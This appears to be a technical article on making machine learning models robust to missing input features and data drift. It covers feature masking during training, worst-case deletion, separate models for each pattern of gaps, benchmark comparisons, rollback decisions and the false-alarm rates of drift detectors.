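A loss of 15 points on one day affects an average the same as a loss of 1 point on each of 15 days, but many organisations would consider the single large loss worse. If a hospital cannot accept a loss of more than 5 points on any day, it cannot use the normal model, however rare the outages are.

If only the worst day matters, leaving the feature out is best, because the baseline loses nothing when the feature is missing. This rule seems too strict, since it also rejects the robust model, which loses at most 1 point and gains 1.5 on almost all other days. A compromise is to give losses more weight than gains. If each point lost counts as much as ten points gained, the normal model scores 2 − 152p and the robust model scores 1.5 − 11.5p. The robust model now beats the normal one above 0.36% downtime, or little more than a day a year, and beats the baseline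 only up to 13%.

### Hiding inputs at random

The simplest way to build a robust model is to hide some inputs at random during training. Suppose a model estimates a tank's temperature from two sensors. The temperature is measured as a difference from its average and has a variance of 1. Sensor A is exact but sometimes fails, and the model then receives a zero in place of its reading. Sensor B always works, but its noise has a variance of 0.2.

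Normal training puts all the weight on A, so the squared error is 0 when A works and 1 when it fails. If training instead hides A in a share *q* of examples, the best linear model gives B a weight of *w* and A the rest, where *w* minimises

q(1 − w)² + 0.2w²

The solution is w = q / (q + 0.2).

| Training | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error when A works | Error when A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
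| A never hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hidden in 20% of examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| A hidden in 80% of examples | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| B only | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Hiding A in 20% of examples removes most of the damage from a failure and lowers accuracy only slightly, but hiding it in 80% makes the model almost as inaccurate as one that never uses A.

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested this kind of training on recordings from earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and vibrating machinery. Each recording had eight channels, and training replaced each channel with zeros 20% of the time. When four channels were missing, a network trained this way detected events with an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.741 for the same network trained on complete recordings. Both versions had an AUC of 1.000 when no channels were missing.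 The training therefore did not seem to worsen detection on complete recordings, but the task was so easy that a small decline could not have shown up.

With seven of the eight channels missing, training with randomly hidden channels raised the AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586. Hiding each channel with 20% probability removes seven in only about one example in 12,000, so the network was trained on almost no examples of such severe loss. That can't fully explain the low AUC, though, because two simpler networks trained the same way reached about 0.75.

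Noisy inputs are a different problem from missing ones. When Kurosawa added noise about three times as strong as the signal, training with random hiding raised the main network's AUC from 0.603 to 0.899. But the two simpler networks given the same training did no better than chance. Kurosawa mostly credits the training, but it evidently isn't enough by itself.

Engineers also have to decide how many inputs to hide during training. *SHIFT* (2026), a system that predicts cancer patients' survival from genetic data, hides a different number each time it uses a patient's record, from none to half, so the model trains on both complete and sparse records. *MIRRAMS* (2025) reports that hiding more inputs helps up to a point, after which accuracy falls, probably because the artificial gaps no longer resemble the real ones.

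### Training for the worst deletion

Randomly hiding features during training prepares a model for typical gaps, but Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, prepared it for the most harmful ones. They treated training as a game in which one player chooses the model's weights and the other deletes up to K features from each example to do as much damage as possible.

For a linear classifier, the second player's best move is easy to find. Each feature adds some amount to the score for the correct answer, so the second player deletes the K features that add the most. The loss for one example is

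max(0, 1 − (total score − sum of the K largest contributions))

Suppose four words in an email contribute 3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to the correct answer, "spam". The total is 3.5, but deleting the first word lowers it to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5. If each word contributed 0.8, the total would be only 3.2, but deleting any one word would still leave 2.4, which gives no loss. This training therefore favours spreading the weight across several words.

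Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers on 50 images of each handwritten digit and then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. Their method lost less accuracy than a standard classifier. They present it as a way to avoid assumptions about which features will disappear, but they chose K, the number of deletions the classifier is trained to withstand, using examples with the same number of deletions as the test. An engineer who didn't know how many features an outage would remove could not have chosen K this way.

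Two later studies suggest that preparing for the average case of missing data works better than preparing for the worst. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) reports that training for random deletions beat Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method at every level of deletion on handwritten digits. In *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014), training with random deletions beat both that method and a standard classifier once more than 10% of pixels were missing. But both studies tested with random deletions, which favoured the methods that trained on them. Spammers choose which words to drop, so the worst case is more relevant to a spam filter than to a camera with dead pixels.

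Training a model for every possible gap can also make it too conservative. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) forecasts a wind farm's output from recent readings at eight neighbouring farms and a weather-based forecast that was always available. A single model trained for the worst case, in which any of the readings could disappear, gave them all weights close to zero, making it nearly the same as the baseline model that never uses them.

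To solve this, they divided the possible gaps into groups and trained for the worst case within each. They first separated cases with and without the farm's own latest reading, which mattered most for forecasts 15 minutes ahead. The next division depended on whether the latest reading from a nearby farm with similar output was available. They also let the weights adjust to whichever readings were missing.

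In the hardest test, each working feed had a 20% chance of failing in any 15-minute period, and each failed feed had a 90% chance of staying down for the next. On average, two thirds of the feeds would be down at any time. The error in 15-minute forecasts was 2.58% when no data were missing. With missing data, it was 16.06% with one group, 7.51% with 20 and 7.43% with 100, so most of the benefit came from treating a few important gaps separately.

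The industry usually fills a gap with the last reading. This worked best when each gap lasted only one period, but its errors grew considerably when gaps lasted longer. In the hardest test, even two groups were enough to beat it. The tests used random failures at a few farms in one region, so storms that knock out several feeds at once could give different results.

### A separate model for each gap

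In the opening example, engineers could also keep two models and switch to the baseline whenever the feature is missing. The average gain would then be 2 − 2p, which is higher than the robust model's at every level of downtime. Switching also helps in the tank example, where separate rules would have an error of 0 when sensor A works and 0.17 when it fails, better than any single rule in the table.

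Switching works only if the system detects that the feature is missing. If the pipeline fills the gap with a plausible number instead, the normal model stays in use and loses 15 points. At 10% downtime, switching beats the robust model only if the system detects the gap in at least 63% of the affected predictions. The robust model doesn't need this detection, as long as the pipeline fills the gap with the same fallback value used in training.

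The number of models is another difficulty. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) points out that P features can produce 2^P combinations of missing and present values, so ten features could require 1,024 models. Many combinations never occur, but others are too rare to learn from. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes a set of health records with 16 combinations, each found in 1 to 243 patients.

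In *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction*, Mertens (2026) simulated patients with three measurements, two of which could be missing. When about 10% of patients lacked at least one of those two measurements, and the two tended to be missing together, fitting a separate model for every combination of available measurements failed in all 1,000 simulations with 200 patients and in 999 of the 1,000 simulations with 1,000 patients.

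Those failure rates partly reflect the design of the simulation. In the larger samples, about 33 patients lacked only the second measurement, and on average 32 of them had the outcome the model was supposed to predict. Such a group has too few patients without the outcome for the usual fitting method to work. A payment counter that crashes for reasons unrelated to fraud would not create such extreme groups.

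Mertens recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap with many plausible values and averages the resulting predictions. Its predictions were much closer to the risk calculated from each patient's complete measurements than those of two simplified versions of the separate-model approach. But the simplified versions better predicted who had the outcome, because the gaps carried information about it. Mertens regards this apparent improvement as misleading, which seems right if a doctor wants to know the risk implied by a patient's measurements. A hospital that only wants to predict the outcome might reasonably use the information in the gaps, although it would become unreliable if doctors changed their reasons for ordering tests.

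Separate models are much easier to build when the training data are complete and features go missing only in use, because engineers can delete a column and train a second model on every example. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes a related method that trains each model on all the examples containing the features it needs. Mertens objects that this is generally valid only when the gaps are unrelated to the patients. That assumption is often false in hospitals but reasonable when a server crashes. A bank with three or four upstream sources could therefore keep a spare model for the loss of each one and use random hiding to prepare for rarer combinations.

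### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, compared 24 kinds of model on tabular data such as credit records. They removed features at random after training and filled the gaps with each feature's average or most common value. The next table gives results for five of these models on tasks with two possible answers. Rank 1 is the most accurate.

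| Model | Rank with all features | Rank with 20% removed | Rank with 40% removed | Accuracy lost with 20% removed | Accuracy lost with 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 22 | 24 | 16.1% | 27.1% |
| CatBoost | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| LightGBM | 5 | 10 | 21 | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| SAINT | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| NODE | 22 | 23 | 20 | 0.9% | 3.1% |

NODE lost the least accuracy of the five, but it started so low that it still ranked next to last when 20% of features were missing. Choosing a model by how little accuracy it loses would therefore be a mistake. CatBoost lost more than NODE but was among the four most accurate models in all three conditions, so an engineer choosing between these two need not give up accuracy for stability. The choice between CatBoost and SAINT is closer and depends on how often many features go missing at once.

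These losses might have been smaller if Cheng and colleagues had masked some features during training. The ranks are averages over four datasets, so they are only a starting point for choosing a model for a particular bank or hospital.

### Checking, pausing, rolling back and retraining

A robust model helps with data gaps its designers expected. Engineers also have to decide what to do when the data change unexpectedly, and the right action can depend on the fault.

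| Action | What it protects against | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Check data before training on them | Wrong formats, missing values and impossible readings | A real change that looks like an error, because the check keeps out the examples the model needs |
| Pause updates | Bad data that would damage the parameters | A real change, because the model cannot learn from it |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Damage that has already reached the parameters | A lasting change, or a feature outage to which the model has adapted |
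| Retrain on a schedule | Gradual drift | A fault in recent data, which the next version learns |
| Retrain after an alarm | A sudden real change | A false alarm, or a broken feed that sets off the alarm and then becomes training data |

Checks are most reliable when they test for something that can't be true, such as a negative age. Many are looser. Leest and colleagues quote a typical rule that raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. This could catch a faulty join between two tables, but it could also reject the data from a successful sales campaign. Holding suspect data for review is safer than deleting it, because engineers can still train on it if the change turns out to be real.

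A pause gives engineers time to find the cause, much as keeping the last good feature file would have done at Cloudflare. Suppose a day of training on bad data would lower accuracy by 2 points, and a day without learning from a real change would lower it by 0.5. If the cause is either bad data or a real change, pausing is better when the chance of bad data is above 20%. The case for pausing weakens the longer the pause lasts, because the model falls further behind a real change.

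Rolling back a model while a feature is still missing is risky because it can undo the model's adaptation to the outage. In the opening example, the normal model loses 15 points at first. An online learner can gradually recover most of that loss by learning to rely on other features. If engineers then restore a snapshot from before the outage, the model depends on the missing feature again, and the 15-point loss returns. An old snapshot, such as one of Monolith's daily ones, becomes useful once the feature is back, although it lacks anything the model has learned since.

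Engineers who remove a feature on purpose can avoid a sudden loss by withdrawing it in stages. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that does this for continually trained ranking models in live use, so that the model can adjust as the feature is withdrawn.

Choosing well among these actions requires knowing the cause, which may be several steps upstream of the first symptom. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses fixed rules for familiar faults and a language model to diagnose the rest. A policy determines whether a person must approve each repair, and the system then checks whether the repair worked. Putting diagnosis before action is sensible, but the paper presents only a design and does not test how often the diagnoses would be right.

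### How reliable are drift alarms?

Retraining after an alarm makes sense only if the alarms are reasonably accurate. One popular measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of older data in each bin, pᵢ, with the share of the day's data, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Chance alone makes each bin's share of examples vary. With n examples a day, the average population stability index (PSI) is roughly (number of bins − 1) / n even if nothing has changed. With ten bins and 50 examples, that is 0.18, and engineers often treat a value above 0.2 as drift.

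Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using census data with 14 features. PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 examples a day, on 29 days with 100, on an average of 12.2 days with 150 and on 1.6 days with 200. With 300 or more, it raised none. A fixed threshold of 0.2 is therefore a poor choice for a small hospital or a rare type of payment. The number of daily examples needed to avoid false alarms may differ elsewhere, since Singh tested only one dataset.

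Other detectors raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average, although a single test with the stated false-alarm rate of 5% should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. A detector can also raise few false alarms because it detects very little. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, maximum mean discrepancy, one of the detectors with the fewest false alarms, missed the change almost every time.

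As with the Perth admission model, even a correct alarm doesn't mean the model has become much less accurate. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) gives a simple example in which the data move within each class but never cross the boundary between classes. An alarm based on the model's errors instead of its inputs would not go off in this case, but that kind of alarm can't work until labels arrive.

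Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested whether acting on drift alarms improves accuracy. They generated streams of 1,000 examples, and each stream had one sudden change near the middle. The models learned continually, and each alarm reset the model. The study covered 36 set-ups, combining four kinds of stream, three kinds of model and three detectors. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 set-ups and lower error in two, with no clear relation in the other eight.

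Whether correct alarms helped depended on the size of the change. In streams where the labels flipped, resetting the model clearly reduced its error, because what it had learned was now wrong. In streams with a mild change, models that kept learning did about as well as models reset at exactly the right moment, and they had lower error than models reset by a real detector's correct alarm.

The link between false alarms and error doesn't prove that the alarms caused the errors. At least one of the detectors monitors the model's mistakes, so a model that was already doing badly could have set off more alarms. The streams were also short and artificial, and a full reset is a drastic response. Vaquet and Hinder cite an earlier study in which drift raised error only marginally on real datasets, which suggests that mild changes may be more common.

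The false-alarm rate can determine whether automatic resets are worthwhile. Suppose a serious change occurs on 1% of days, and a detector catches 90% of these changes but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other days. Only about 15% of its alarms are real. If a reset gains 5 points after a serious change and loses 1 point after a false alarm, more than one alarm in six must be real for automatic resets to help on average, so this detector falls just short. Cutting false alarms to 1% of the other days raises the real share to about 48%, well above that threshold. But if the changes are mild and a reset gains only half a point, more than two alarms in three must be real, and engineers would do better to let the model keep learning.
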